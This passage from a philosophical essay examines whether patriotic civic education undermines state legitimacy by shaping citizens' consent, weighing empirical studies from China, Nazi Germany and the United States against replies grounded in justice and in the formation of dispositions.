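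She concludes that parents should have considerable freedom to choose the outlook in which their children are educated, provided the children also learn about other outlooks and learn to respect the people who hold them. She thinks an openly committed teacher may be better at teaching respect than a neutral one, because only a teacher with a known view can show pupils how to be fair to its opponents. A patriotic teacher who told Luis the full story of Parks, and put the case against the constitution as ably as its critics would, might do him more good than a colleague who kept her opinion to herself.

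A patriotic curriculum for everyone clearly teaches a worldview that the state has picked, so her argument counts against it. Acting on her argument would also change who shapes students' views. If Dana's parents chose a school that teaches love of country and Luis's parents chose one that doesn't, critics would find it harder to accuse the state of producing Dana's support, even if the state paid for both schools.

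However, this variety is spread across children, and Dana still goes to only one school. In a district with five schools and five outlooks, she may meet less disagreement than she would in a common school whose staff often disagree. That depends largely on how seriously her school takes the duty to teach about other views. Parents may also all choose the same thing. Levine suspects that most Americans want schools to teach patriotism, and if he is right, five independent schools might offer five versions of the tired seamstress story. The state would not have written any of these versions, but it would have educated the parents who asked for them.

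### A new textbook in China

If rival influences protect pupils, schools should change their attitudes a lot where the state also controls the other influences on them, and only a little where it does not. Political scientists and economists have measured these effects in several countries, though seldom to answer this question.

The best-designed of these studies comes from China, where the government introduced a new high school politics course between 2004 and 2010. Officials said openly that they wanted to shape students' beliefs. The new textbooks stressed the rule of law and China's own form of democracy, and the word "election" appeared 120 times in them, compared with twice in the old ones. Provinces adopted the course in different years, each starting with pupils entering high school. Two pupils in the same province, born a year apart, could therefore study different books for three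 years.

Cantoni, Chen and colleagues used this timetable in *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017) to isolate the effect of the course. They surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. For each province that switched, they compared students from before and after the change, then subtracted the difference between the same year groups in provinces where the books had not changed. This removes the effect of anything that made younger students everywhere think differently from older ones, and of any lasting difference between provinces.

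Students who had taken the new course trusted government officials more, thought bribery less common, considered China more democratic and had more doubts about free markets. Most of these shifts were between 10 and 20 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. The share of students who rated their trust in local government at four out of five, for example, rose by nearly 12 percentage points. The researchers also calculated persuasion rates, the percentage of students who adopted a view because of the course, among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate across all questions was 8 per cent, and the rate exceeded 20 per cent for more than a quarter of them. Earlier research had put the rate for the American channel Fox News at about 3 to 8 per cent.

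The course failed in some of its aims. Students' attitudes to environmental protection moved, if anything, away from what the government wanted. Their sense of being Chinese rather than citizens of the world grew slightly, but the change could easily be due to chance, and only one question measured it. This weak evidence suggests that lessons about institutions can increase trust in a government without increasing love of country, and the consent objection is more about trust in the government.

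Only 18.6 per cent of the students invited to take the online survey completed it, so Cantoni and colleagues sent recruiters round the dormitories with a paper version. Of 446 earlier non-respondents, 347 completed it, and the effects were in the same direction on 8 of 12 measures. Many students were willing to give unflattering answers, since 65 per cent rated their trust in local government at three or below, though fear of the authorities might still have affected some responses. It is harder to say how far the results apply to other Chinese students. Those who get into Peking University have learned their textbooks unusually well, but they also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government.

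The comparison is also between two official courses, so it shows only what the government gained by rewriting its textbook. The total effect of twelve years in Chinese schools could be much larger.

### Childhood under the Nazis

Few governments have tried harder to shape children than Nazi Germany's. Teachers worked racial ideology into the whole curriculum, membership of the Hitler Youth was compulsory, and the regime ran the press, radio and cinema. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for lasting effects in two national surveys from 1996 and 2006, which included about 5,300 people of German descent in 264 towns and cities. They classified respondents as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions about Jews.

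Among people born in other decades, 3.6 per cent met this definition. The figure was 5.8 percentage points higher for people born in the 1930s, after allowing for education and other personal characteristics. They were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, and they answered the questions at least half a century later.

The effect varied widely. Voigtländer and Voth compared the surveys with votes for anti-Semitic parties between 1890 and 1912. Where those parties had done well, growing up under the Nazis produced many more committed anti-Semites than it did elsewhere. A former Hitler Youth member they quote recalled that children like him "never had a chance" unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their opposition, and that few were.

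The number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head, however, did not help predict where the indoctrination had worked best. Voigtländer and Voth infer that schools and youth organisations accounted for most of the effect. That may be right, but every town had both, so the data cannot separate the effect of the classroom from that of the Hitler Youth. People born in the 1930s also shared a wartime childhood. And the survey measured hatred of Jews, which is different from support for a state, let alone one that no longer existed.

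### Civics courses in the United States

Early American findings were much less dramatic. Langton and Jennings (1968), in *Political Socialization and the High School Civics Curriculum in the United States*, compared high school students who had taken civics with students who had not on knowledge, interest in politics, cynicism about government and tolerance. They also asked whether all nations should have the American system of government. Their national sample was randomly selected, as Owen (2011) notes. They found that the number of social studies courses students had taken made little difference to their outlook. On one outcome, the coefficient for white students was 0.07, meaning that a difference of one standard deviation in coursework went with a difference of 0.07 standard deviations in the result.

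Levine rejects the 1968 study, although its result would support his view that the danger of brainwashing is slight. In *civic ed does work*, a blog post answering the political theorist James Murphy, he says he cannot imagine citing the study as though it were still relevant. He argues that newer evidence shows civic education improving attitudes as well as knowledge, which makes his view of the danger harder to maintain. The two positions are compatible if the programmes he admires, such as moderated discussions of controversial issues, change attitudes by giving pupils more to think about. But then the danger is slight because of how teachers run these programmes, not because school competes with many other influences.

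Later American results are mixed, which Owen attributes partly to differences between schools in the amount and quality of civic education. One experiment summarised in *Civic Knowledge and Cognitive Skills* (2018) found that a civics curriculum had no effect on support for civil liberties in three follow-up surveys. Jung and Gopalan (2023) studied states that require pupils to pass a civics test to graduate and detected no effect on whether young people voted. However, turnout is a poor measure of consent, because someone can revere the constitution and still not vote.

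*Promoting Identity Development, Multicultural Attitudes and Civic Engagement through Ethnic Studies* (Gillespie, Morency and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 535 ninth-grade students in Minneapolis in 2021 and 2022. The schools had placed some of them in an ethnic studies class more or less by chance, which made the study close to one with random assignment. Those students explored their own ethnic and racial identity more than the others did, and this made them slightly more favourable to multiculturalism, with an estimated indirect effect of 0.05. So a class with quite different aims from the Pledge also changed attitudes, but not by much.

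### Does the pattern fit?

The effects look large in Nazi Germany, moderate in China and small in the United States, which is also how these states rank by how much they controlled what else children heard. But the figures are hard to compare, because the German one covers an entire childhood, the Chinese one covers a change of textbook, and most of the American ones cover a single course. Nobody has measured the same treatment in all three places.

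Comparisons within countries are more revealing, and they support Levine less. If rival sources weaken the school's influence, Chinese students who follow foreign media should have responded less to the new textbook. Cantoni and colleagues found that these students held different opinions from their classmates but that the course had not affected them significantly less. In Germany, indoctrination was more effective in towns where people already shared the prejudice, but not in towns where more households had radios that carried the regime's broadcasts. Agreement between the school and the neighbours seems to have mattered more there than the reach of the state's other channels.

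In a democracy, parents, coaches and television presenters may all be patriotic without anyone controlling them. Where they are, a patriotic lesson is likely to take hold. Brighouse warned of a similar problem, that teachers might reinforce what children absorb elsewhere.

The weak American results are also ambiguous. A civics course might change little because other people contradict it, as Levine supposes, or because parents, television and ten years of earlier lessons have already told the pupils the same thing. Langton and Jennings's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, since the students who skipped civics had presumably grown up with the Pledge as well. If almost every American child hears the same positive story, as Levine believes, comparing American children with one another will not show the story's effect.

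It helps to look at pupils who are likely to hear different things outside school. Matthew Nelsen, a political scientist, used a 2005 survey of young Americans and two datasets from 2017 and 2018. He found that civics courses were associated with greater external efficacy, the belief that government responds to people like oneself, among white youth but not among Black or Latino youth. If the courses only repeated what pupils hear elsewhere, they should have added most for those who seldom hear such reassurance. Instead, they seem to have raised efficacy among pupils whose own dealings with government were more likely to confirm what they were taught. Among Black and Latino respondents, the courses appeared to increase acts of public voice. These are mostly correlations, but they suggest that experience can counter a school's lessons more effectively than any preacher or advertiser.

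Levine's better argument is that clumsy attempts to make children patriotic can backfire. Cantoni and colleagues mention evidence that this happened to policies for assimilating German Americans in the early twentieth century. Levine also describes helping local students, all children of colour, to interview people about segregation in their school system. The students learned that the schools had deliberately excluded people like them for generations, and they became more attached to the place. One told a friend from the richer county next door, "You have the Mall, but we have the history!" If crude methods often fail and honest ones often succeed, then P3 is wrong about a good many classrooms, even where students have few other influences.

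Where the crude methods do work, they can matter without amounting to brainwashing. Suppose 48 per cent of a country's adults would support its constitution without any patriotic schooling, and schooling persuades 8 per cent of the rest, the median rate in the Chinese study. Support rises to just over 52 per cent, so the constitution has majority support only because of the lessons. Levine's reply still holds for most of the consent, since most of the supporters would have consented anyway. If 80 per cent would have supported the constitution without the lessons, the same rate of persuasion would add less than two points, and the majority would not depend on it.

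## The reply that legitimacy rests on justice, not consent

P1 makes legitimacy depend on the free consent of most citizens, so anyone who accepts it should worry about a majority that consents only because of patriotic lessons. Many political philosophers do not accept P1. They hold that a state earns the right to rule by governing justly, even over people who have never consented.

Someone who rejects P1 can grant the rest of the objection. Dana's support for the constitution may well be unfree, because the story of the tired seamstress would have won her support for a worse constitution too. But if the state never needed her consent, it loses no legitimacy by making that consent unfree. Similarly, if a man forges a neighbour's signature on a permit for a garden shed in a town where sheds need no permit, he acts dishonestly, but the shed is still legal. P4 then forbids nothing here, since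 it applies only when a state undermines its own legitimacy.

American schools teach children the Declaration of Independence's claim that governments derive "their just powers from the consent of the governed". An official who defends the Pledge by denying P1 would have to tell the same children that this claim is false, or at least that it doesn't mean what it seems to. Only reasonably just states can use this reply, and it does not excuse lessons that wrong pupils in some other way, for instance by misleading them.

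### A duty to support just institutions

Rawls gave the reply its best-known foundation in *A Theory of Justice*. He argued that people have natural duties, such as the duty not to be cruel, which bind them regardless of what they have agreed to. One of these is a duty of justice, which requires people to support and comply with just institutions that apply to them, and to help set up such institutions where there are none, if they can do so without too much hardship. The institutions need only be about as just as anyone could reasonably expect in the circumstances.

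If Rawls is right and the United States is just enough, Dana and Luis both owe it their support, whatever they tell the pollster. Luis can't cancel this duty by saying no, just as he can't cancel his duty not to hit strangers by pointing out that he never promised. This is a claim about what citizens owe, whereas legitimacy is a right that the state has. But the two are closely connected if legitimate decisions create duties to obey, which Prendergast (2023), in *Political Legitimacy as Grounded in the Wills of Citizens*, treats as the mainstream view.

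The philosopher Allen Buchanan reaches a similar result without relying on a duty to obey. In a 2002 article, he called a government legitimate if it is morally justified in wielding political power, and treated whether citizens owe it obedience as a separate question. In his view, a government meets this standard if it does a credible job of protecting the basic human rights of everyone it rules and respects those rights in the process. He thinks that no actual state has the consent of everyone it rules, and that protecting people from murder and torture is too important to wait for that consent.

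Buchanan does care how rulers come to power. He holds that citizens are moral equals, so a theory of legitimacy must explain why a few of them should make laws for the rest, and he requires democracy where it is possible. Christiano gives equality an even larger role in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*. He argues that a democratic assembly has authority because it gives each person an equal say, and that its decisions lose that authority when it knowingly violates core democratic or liberal rights.

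These democratic accounts do not require consent, since a voter who had an equal say must accept the result even if she hates it. But they still leave some room to object to patriotic schooling. An equal say is worth having because people can use it to express their own judgments. If the state had trained most voters to approve of the party in power, each would still have one vote, but the state would have influenced many of those votes. Lessons that praise the constitution do less of this damage than lessons that praise the government, because rival parties can all claim to love the constitution.

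David Estlund, another theorist of democracy, argues that authority can rest on "normative consent," which doesn't require anyone to actually consent. His *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* describes this as a new theory of authority. His book *Democratic Authority* gives the example of a flight attendant who, after a plane crash, tells a passenger to do as she says so that they can help the injured. Estlund argues that the passenger is under her authority even if he refuses, because it would be wrong of him not to agree. A state might have authority over its citizens for the same reason.

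Suppose the flight attendant had drugged the passengers' drinks during the flight to make them obedient. Her authority after the crash would be neither greater nor smaller, because it never depended on what the passengers thought of her. Similarly, people who deny P1 think that patriotic schooling neither adds to a state's legitimacy nor reduces it. They can still say that drugging the passengers was wrong, and they can object to manipulative schooling too.

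### Power that reasonable citizens could accept

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls proposed that political power is proper only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens "may reasonably be expected to endorse" in the light of ideals acceptable to them as reasonable and rational people. This principle covers essentials such as basic rights, not every tax or speed limit. It appears to require only hypothetical consent. On Brighouse's reading, it does not require full justice either, because Rawls thinks a constitution can be legitimate without carrying out his theory of justice.

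Much depends on who counts as reasonable. Edenberg, in *Civic Education*, finds three requirements in Rawls. Reasonable citizens respect one another as free and equal people who deserve fair terms of cooperation. They recognise that conscientious people can weigh the same evidence and still disagree about how to live. They also accept that they must offer reasons other citizens could share when they argue about basic justice or constitutional essentials, because otherwise the use of power would be illegitimate.

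Eamonn Callan, a philosopher of education who replied to Brighouse in *Liberal Legitimacy, Justice, and Civic Education* (2000), had earlier applied the idea to parents. He argued that parents who object to their children becoming autonomous are to some degree unreasonable. Brighouse infers that, to the same degree, these parents' consent does not help to legitimate the state and their objections do not count against it. This already departs from P1, because consent now matters only if the person giving it meets a moral standard.

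But schools help to decide who meets the standard. Rawls wanted them to make children reasonable, and if being reasonable includes accepting his principle of legitimacy, a state can teach pupils the test they will use to judge it and then discount anyone who rejects that test. Edenberg would have schools teach only the first two requirements, because a state that hopes to include as many citizens as possible cannot justify demanding the third. Edenberg's concern is inclusiveness, but the proposal also makes the argument less circular, because a child who has learned to respect other people and to expect disagreement has not yet learned to approve of any particular constitution.

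Brighouse objects more generally to appeals to what citizens would accept. He thinks it is empty to call a state legitimate because autonomous citizens would have accepted its actions, unless the state has made sure that each person could become autonomous. "Empty" is too strong, because it may be true that Dana would endorse the constitution if she knew all about it, even though her school kept her from learning it all. But a state that has made this claim harder to test is in a poor position to rely on it.

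Song (2012), in *Rawls's Liberal Principle of Legitimacy*, reads Rawls in a way that gives the reply less support than it seems to need. According to Song, legitimacy rests on citizens' endorsement of the constitution on the basis of their own wider moral or religious views, rather than on consent or the state's conformity with justice. A Catholic might support freedom of worship because she believes nobody can force faith, and an atheist because he wants the church to leave him alone.

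If the endorsement has to be real, P2 raises the same doubt about it as about consent. The Catholic's support passes the test fairly easily, because it depends on what she believes about faith and would disappear if the constitution established a compulsory church. Dana's warm feeling about Rosa Parks isn't connected to her other beliefs in this way, so it is hard to say what constitutional change would end it.

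### Rights that need no vote

The philosopher Gina Schouten gave the most careful version of the reply in 2018, answering the charge that civic education unfairly biases people in the state's favour. She distinguishes two ideas of citizenship. Citizens in the ordinary sense are the people who live in a country, and their majority support can make a policy legitimate. But liberal theorists also use an idealised citizen to work out what a state may do. This citizen can form and revise a view of the good life and live by fair terms of cooperation, and has an interest in protecting both abilities. Schouten argues that actual people share this interest whether or not they notice it, because they would all benefit from finding fair terms for living together despite deep disagreement.

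Schouten argues that some laws serve that interest so clearly that they need no vote to be legitimate. Her main example is freedom of conscience. A state that protects it acts legitimately even if most of the population would rather it didn't. Schouten grants that if a school conditions children to value freedom of conscience, their later support may have no power to legitimate the law. But the law didn't need their support, because it was already legitimate on the same grounds that justified the lessons. Her defence fails if schools condition support for any institution or policy that lacks this independent justification.

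The end of bus segregation in Montgomery supports Schouten's view. Federal judges ordered it in 1956 without asking whether most voters in Alabama agreed, and few people now think they should have asked. A teacher today who tells six-year-olds that segregated buses were wrong, without trying to be neutral, may well get them to agree without assessing the claim for themselves. On Schouten's account, this doesn't make the laws against segregation any less legitimate, and they would be legitimate even if the lesson had failed.

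Patriotic civic education usually aims at much more than this. Dana's lesson leaves her fond of the American constitution as a whole, including the electoral college and the rule that gives Wyoming as many senators as California. Someone could reject both without threatening anybody's freedom of conscience, and many democracies have neither. Love of the United States in particular is even harder to derive from interests shared by citizens of every free country. Schouten was defending civic education of the kind Gutmann proposed, not the Pledge, and she allows that parts of Gutmann's plan may also condition students to support things that do need actual consent.

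A school would also find it hard to keep the approval it produces within these limits. A pupil who learns to revere the Supreme Court for protecting minorities may still revere it when it rules on campaign finance. A good teacher could perhaps help sixteen-year-olds judge the two kinds of ruling separately, but a seven-year-old is unlikely to grasp the distinction.

Schouten's argument is about particular uses of power, and she treats the legitimacy of whole regimes as a distinct though related matter. P1, however, concerns the state. Protecting freedom of speech may be legitimate without a vote, but it could still be an open question why this government is entitled to protect it rather than another that would do so equally well.

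### Why this state and not another

A. John Simmons thinks that theories based on justice cannot answer that question. He argued in a 1999 article that a state's benefits can justify having it, but that its right to impose duties on a particular person depends on its dealings with that person. This distinction underlies his objection to hypothetical consent.

Simmons had earlier imagined an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, which helps philosophers find jobs and get published, and charges them dues to fund this work. The Institute is scrupulously just. One day it sends a bill to a philosopher who has never had anything to do with it. She may have good reason not to obstruct an organisation that does so much good, but the Institute's virtues don't seem to oblige her to pay.

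Jeremy Waldron defended the natural duty of justice against this example in 1993. Unlike philosophers, who can do without an Institute, people who live side by side need a common way of settling disputes. If two farmers claim the same field, they need a single authority to decide between them, because a second one might decide the other way. When a state already does this justly, its residents must not undermine it, even though they did not choose it. This explains why Dana should pay her taxes to the United States and not to New Zealand, even if New Zealand is more just.

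The explanation is less convincing when one state takes over another's territory. Suppose Canada annexed Vermont without violence and governed it slightly more justly than the United States had. Vermont would still have one just and effective authority, but most people would doubt that Canada had acquired the right to rule it. Buchanan can reply that Canada would be a usurper because it wrongfully displaced a legitimate government.

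However, many governments that now seem legitimate are descended from usurpers, and it is natural to think they became legitimate partly because people came to accept them. Suppose Canada annexed Vermont, its schools there spent thirty years teaching children to love Canada, and 90 per cent of Vermonters now approve of Canadian rule. If their approval makes that rule legitimate, it surely matters how Canada obtained it. A defender of the reply would have to say that thirty years of good government made the rule legitimate, and that neither the approval nor the teaching made any difference.

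Simmons's distinction casts doubt on the reply, but it does not vindicate P1, because he requires each person's consent, not just most people's. He concludes that hardly any state has a right to rule most of its citizens. Brighouse wants a middle position, in which a majority's free consent helps make the state legitimate for everybody. But Luis's classmate, who heard the full story of Parks and told the pollster no, could fairly ask why Dana's yes, or even Luis's, should give the state any right to rule her.

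Perhaps the state owes a citizen who objects an answer, and not just a count of the people who disagree with her. Levitov (2010), in *Legitimacy beyond Consent*, criticises treating justification as abstract reasoning about what people could accept, with only a secondary role for the actual beliefs of those the state coerces. If those beliefs matter, a school that keeps pupils from forming objections spares the state from having to answer them. This position gives actual attitudes some importance without making them the source of the state's authority, and it may be the easiest part of Brighouse's view to keep if P1 is false.

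### When justice and legitimacy conflict

Brighouse considers a related reply, which keeps the consent condition but ranks it below justice. According to this reply, if a country needs civic education to be just, the damage to its legitimacy is no objection. Brighouse is sceptical because this would make legitimacy "a far less interesting condition" than liberals usually suppose, but he adds that the reply is hard to evaluate without a theory of how justice and legitimacy are related.

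He seems to worry that a condition that always gives way would never stop a just state from doing anything. He describes liberalism as a self-limiting doctrine, whose theory of legitimacy restricts what a state may do even for the sake of justice. Many liberals do think this way, but that isn't much of an argument against those who don't, since a dull theory of legitimacy could still be the right one.

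The loyalty drug provides a better argument. Suppose the drug would get a slightly fairer tax law through a referendum. If justice always comes first, it is hard to see why the government should not use it. People who rank justice first will want to say that drugging voters is itself unjust, and they may be right, though Brighouse was less sure. But if the drug is unjust because it bypasses people's judgment, then patriotic lessons that bypass people's judgment are also unjust to that extent. Anyone who denies P1 outright must likewise accept either that justice permits the drug, which is hard to believe, or that it also counts against the lessons the reply was meant to protect.

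A defender might answer that the drug is worse because nobody can resist it or find out about it later, whereas Dana can always go to the library. That difference is real, but it only makes patriotic lessons a milder case of the same wrong.

Ranking legitimacy above justice also has problems. *Toleration, Liberty* (2012), a blog post, defends the view that a coercive law is justified only if each person has sufficient reason to endorse it. It answers a critic who complained that this view forces people to tolerate injustice whenever others disagree with them about what justice requires. If the critic is right, black passengers in Montgomery would have had to tolerate segregated buses because white voters disagreed that segregation was unjust. A supporter of the view can reply that white voters had sufficient reason to endorse desegregation even if they refused to see it. But then the test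 depends on a judgment about whose reasons are good, much as the justice-based reply does.

Lawyers have a version of this dispute about whether judges should be able to strike down laws. Waldron and other sceptics accuse supporters of the practice of putting justice before legitimacy, by assuming that judges should prevail because they know best. Hickey (2022), in *Legitimacy—not Justice—and the Case for Judicial Review*, challenges that accusation and bases the case for judicial review on legitimacy instead. Waldron can consistently hold that people can have a duty to support just institutions they did not choose, and that no small group is entitled to decide for everyone else what justice is. But the second position creates a problem for an education ministry that wants to rely on the first. If the ministry says that its lessons need no consent because the state is just, it settles in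 its own favour a question on which citizens disagree.

Brighouse admits that he does not know which value should yield when justice and legitimacy conflict, or even what sort of theory would help to decide. He also acknowledges that children have an interest in growing up under just institutions, so if a state could not enforce justice without the lessons he condemns, his concern for legitimacy might harm the children it is meant to protect. He is confident that liberal justice can do without such lessons, though whether it can depends partly on what keeps a state stable. He objects that many advocates of these lessons assume, without argument, that legitimacy should yield.

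This conclusion is more modest than P4. If Brighouse cannot say that legitimacy should ever take priority over justice, we can rely on P4 only where the two do not conflict. The Rosa Parks lesson seems to be such a case, because Luis's class learned about an injustice at least as well as Dana's did.

### Consent as evidence of justice

Even if justice alone gives a state the right to rule, someone still has to find out whether the state is just. The philosopher Fabienne Peter, whose account Prendergast discusses, imagines that the British Parliament had cancelled Brexit through a series of haphazard votes, and that this was the right decision although nobody could have known it. If the facts about what ought to be done were enough to make a decision legitimate, this one would have been legitimate. Peter thinks they are not enough, because legitimacy is supposed to settle what to do, and facts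 that nobody can know cannot settle that. On her account, at least one citizen must have access to whatever makes the decision legitimate.

This requirement does not bring back P1, because one well-informed person would satisfy it. Peter gives priority to the justified beliefs of people who know what should be done, and turns to citizens' wills only when no such person is available. She fears that citizens' wills are too arbitrary to come first, since separating migrant children from their parents at a border would not become legitimate just because voters wanted it.

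Prendergast defends the view that legitimacy rests on citizens' wills and argues that Peter's categories are less distinct than they look. If what ought to be done ultimately depends on people's attitudes, then a theory that bases legitimacy on facts about what ought to be done becomes one that bases it on people's wills. A state that shaped those attitudes might then be shaping the facts that were supposed to justify it.

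An obvious way to find out whether a state is just is to ask the people who live in it. They know how the police speak to them and whether the courts take their accounts seriously, things a minister may not know. Their consent could therefore be evidence that the state is just, even if it contributed nothing to the state's right to rule.

Patriotic schooling can make citizens' endorsement of their state weaker evidence that the state is just, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 90 per cent of citizens endorse their state if it is just, and 30 per cent if it is unjust. A visitor who thinks the state equally likely to be just or unjust asks one citizen at random, who endorses it. That answer is three times as likely in a just state as in an unjust one, so the visitor should now be 75 per cent confident that the state is just. If patriotic schooling raises the two rates to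 95 and 90 per cent, the same answer should raise her confidence from 50 per cent to only about 51.

The third row of the table adds a country whose lessons, like Luis's, make people slower to endorse any state and much slower to endorse a bad one.

| Schooling (invented figures) | Endorse a just state | Endorse an unjust state | Chance the state is just after one yes | Chance the state is just after one no |
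|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special effort | 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| Patriotic | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Critical | 85% | 10% | 89% | 14% |

Patriotic schooling produces the most support, but that support is the least informative about whether the state is just. It also makes dissent less informative, because a visitor who meets a critic can be less sure that something is wrong. Nearly all of this loss of information comes from the schooling's effect in the unjust state, where it raises support by sixty points. In the just state, where support was already high, it adds only five.

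A bigger poll would help less than one might expect. If the visitor knew that just states get exactly 95 per cent and unjust ones exactly 90, she could tell which kind she was in by polling a few thousand people, but in practice nobody knows such rates to within five points. If the rates were 90 and 30, she could be wrong by nearly thirty points on both and still reach the right conclusion.

A state that bases its right to rule on justice therefore has its own reason to prefer Luis's lesson to Dana's. This reason is weaker than Brighouse's objection, because poor evidence does not make a just state unjust. There are also other ways to check whether a state is just, such as prison records, death rates and the number of people trying to leave. A government might accept some loss of evidence if patriotic lessons did enough good.

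But some injustices come to light mainly because the people who suffer them complain. If Montgomery's schools had persuaded every child, black and white, that segregated seating was fair, the buses would have been just as unjust, and fewer people like Parks would have said so. A minister who is sure her state is just may think its lessons conceal no injustice, but a minister in an unjust state could be equally sure, especially if its schools had taught him that it was just.

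## The reply that teaching dispositions leaves judgment free

The minister could try to avoid choosing between loyal citizens and honest critics. Her schools could teach children to care about their country and to hate unfairness, then let them decide as adults whether the government deserves support.

The reply is that schools may form the feelings and habits that judgment needs, provided they leave open what pupils conclude about the state. A seven-year-old who learns to hate unfairness has not consented to anything. When a pollster asks her opinion of the state at twenty-seven, she will draw on that feeling and everything else she has learned, and the conclusion will be her own. If patriotic civic education works like this, P3 is false, because the school has helped her become able to judge the state but has not produced her judgment.

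The proviso matters because the loyalty drug also works through a disposition. People who drink it feel loyal, but nobody tells them how to vote in the referendum. A defender of patriotic lessons therefore has to show that the feelings the lessons instil differ from the drug's in some relevant way.

### Learning to be repelled by bigotry

Gutmann argues that some feelings must come before reasons. Suppose a teacher presents bigotry as one view of the good life among many, then criticises it because bigots do not treat other people's views as equally good. A child who sees nothing wrong with despising people will take this as an accurate description of bigots rather than a criticism. In a passage that Brighouse quotes, Gutmann writes that the liberal reasons against bigotry are "quite impotent in the absence of such sensibilities".

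Gutmann reads John Stuart Mill as wanting schools to stay neutral among good ways of life so that children could choose as freely as possible. She answers that without some prior limits our choices would be "endless and meaningless" (quoted in Hauptli's 2026 course notes, *Gutmann On How Our Democratic Society Should Make Decisions About Education*). In *Democracy & Democratic Education*, she accepts that this means no education can maximise both individual freedom and civic virtue.

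Brighouse raises a puzzle about schools that teach critical thinking. They tell pupils that weighing evidence is a better route to the truth than trusting the authorities, so a sharp pupil might ask why the authorities gave some values a head start. Brighouse answers that child development leaves schools no alternative, and that they can make up for it by inviting pupils to examine those values later.

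The bigotry example supports the reply well because the feeling is about how people treat one another, not about any government. A child in Montgomery in 1955 who found bigotry repellent had a reason to condemn the city's segregated buses. Unlike the drug, the feeling affects her opinion of the state in a way that depends on what the state does.

But Gutmann wants schools to form other dispositions. She holds that a child's good includes identifying with the politics of her society and taking part in it. Brighouse objects that a good citizen of a liberal democracy may stay out of politics, except perhaps when justice is under threat. The argument about bigotry does not help Gutmann here, because it would be odd to claim that a pupil cannot appreciate the reasons for and against the electoral college until she has learned to identify with American politics.

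### How a sense of justice grows

Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, describes in much more detail how a child might come to care about fairness. He divides the process into three stages.

In the morality of authority, a small child obeys rules he cannot assess, because he does not yet have the concept of justification. He comes to love his parents only if they plainly love him first. He loves and trusts them, so he takes on their rules and feels guilty when he breaks them.

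In the morality of association, he learns what people expect of a good classmate, a good teammate and eventually a good citizen. To do this, he must learn to see things from other people's points of view. When the rules are fair and he sees others follow them, he begins to trust those people and feels guilty if he lets them down.

In the morality of principles, a person understands the ideas of justice behind the rules. Once he realises that just institutions have benefited him and the people he cares about, he comes to want to act justly even towards strangers. This desire also makes him willing to reform unjust institutions, including his own country's.

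At every stage, the child's new feeling responds to something she can observe, such as her parents' love or her classmates' fairness. If Rawls is right, a state that treats a child's family badly will find it harder to win her over. Nelsen found that civics courses were associated with more confidence in government among white pupils, but not among Black or Latino pupils, which is roughly what this account would predict. However, children respond to what they believe about institutions, and schools supply many of those beliefs. Dana's lesson, for example, describes a country in which everyone did the right thing once Parks had pointed out the problem.

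In section 78, Rawls considers someone who suspects that his conscience is only a compulsion left over from childhood. Rawls's answer applies to a well-ordered society, whose institutions are just and whose members know and accept the principles behind them. People would choose these principles if they did not know their position in society. Rawls argues that in choosing these principles, people would also agree to whatever moral teaching was needed to make them effective, so nobody in such a society could object to that teaching.

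He also sets limits on how schools may teach. Instruction must be as reasoned as the pupil's understanding permits, must not exploit human weakness, and should prepare the child at each stage for the justification that will come later. Under these conditions, he argues, nobody's conscience is a compulsion "cleverly installed by those in authority", and everyone will eventually be able to explain the principles without relying on their teachers.

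No existing government can use this defence as it stands, because none governs a well-ordered society. The defence also relies on hypothetical agreement, and Brighouse requires actual consent too. But its limits on teaching are useful in any society, and Dana's lesson breaks them. A six-year-old can understand that people held meetings and handed out leaflets, so the lesson could have been more reasoned. It also doesn't prepare the child for a later justification, because she will have to unlearn the story of the tired seamstress before she can understand the boycott.

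### Hand's test for indoctrination

Gutmann and Rawls both assume that some values are safe to teach before children can assess them. Hand (2018), in *Moral education and indoctrination*, offers a way to tell which ones. He counts teaching as indoctrination if it leaves pupils holding beliefs on some basis other than evidence and argument, whatever the teacher intended. The philosopher John White, by contrast, thinks a teacher indoctrinates only if she is trying to prevent reflection.

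When reasonable people can interpret the evidence for a belief in more than one way, a teacher cannot prove it to her class. To get all of them to accept it, she has to rely on pressure, charm or some other manipulation. Hand thinks beliefs acquired this way are hard to shift, because contrary evidence has little effect on a belief that never rested on evidence. But if there is a sound argument for a standard, a teacher can instil the habit of following it and also give pupils the argument, without indoctrinating them.

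He thinks there is such an argument for basic moral standards. People are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, so anyone might hope to win a fight. They care less about strangers than about themselves and their families, and there are not enough resources to satisfy everybody. Any group of them is therefore prone to conflict. They can reduce the danger by holding themselves and one another to rules against killing, stealing and lying, and to requirements such as keeping promises and helping people in need.

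White imagines a pupil who accepts all this but points out that society will not collapse if she steals some sweets from the newsagent. Hand replies that the argument gives her a reason to become someone who doesn't steal. In the shop, her habits and her dread of feeling guilty should stop her. The argument is meant for quieter moments, when she wonders whether those habits are worth having. She might decide to fake them, but Hand thinks such a pretence is hard to keep up with family and friends, and that most people care at least a little about those they would harm.

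This is a good model for the reply, because the disposition guides the pupil day to day but remains open to argument. By Hand's test, a school may teach fairness as firmly as it likes, but it may not teach as firmly that the US Constitution deserves support, because informed people disagree about that.

The test is harder to apply to a song or a flag ceremony, which may strengthen a feeling without stating any belief. Feelings about a country therefore need a different test.

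### From reasoning skills to a presumption

We can ask how well we could predict a person's judgment of her state if we knew one of her dispositions but nothing about the state.

Learning to reason commits a student to almost no particular conclusions. If Luis has learned to distinguish an anecdote from a statistic, he can use that skill on the government's claims or its critics'. But skills do not make anyone decent. Rawls points out that a manipulator also needs to be good at seeing things from other people's point of view.

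We can predict more from a concern for fairness, but only once we know what the state is like. If Luis gets upset when a teacher punishes the wrong child, we can expect him to dislike a state that imprisons the wrong people.

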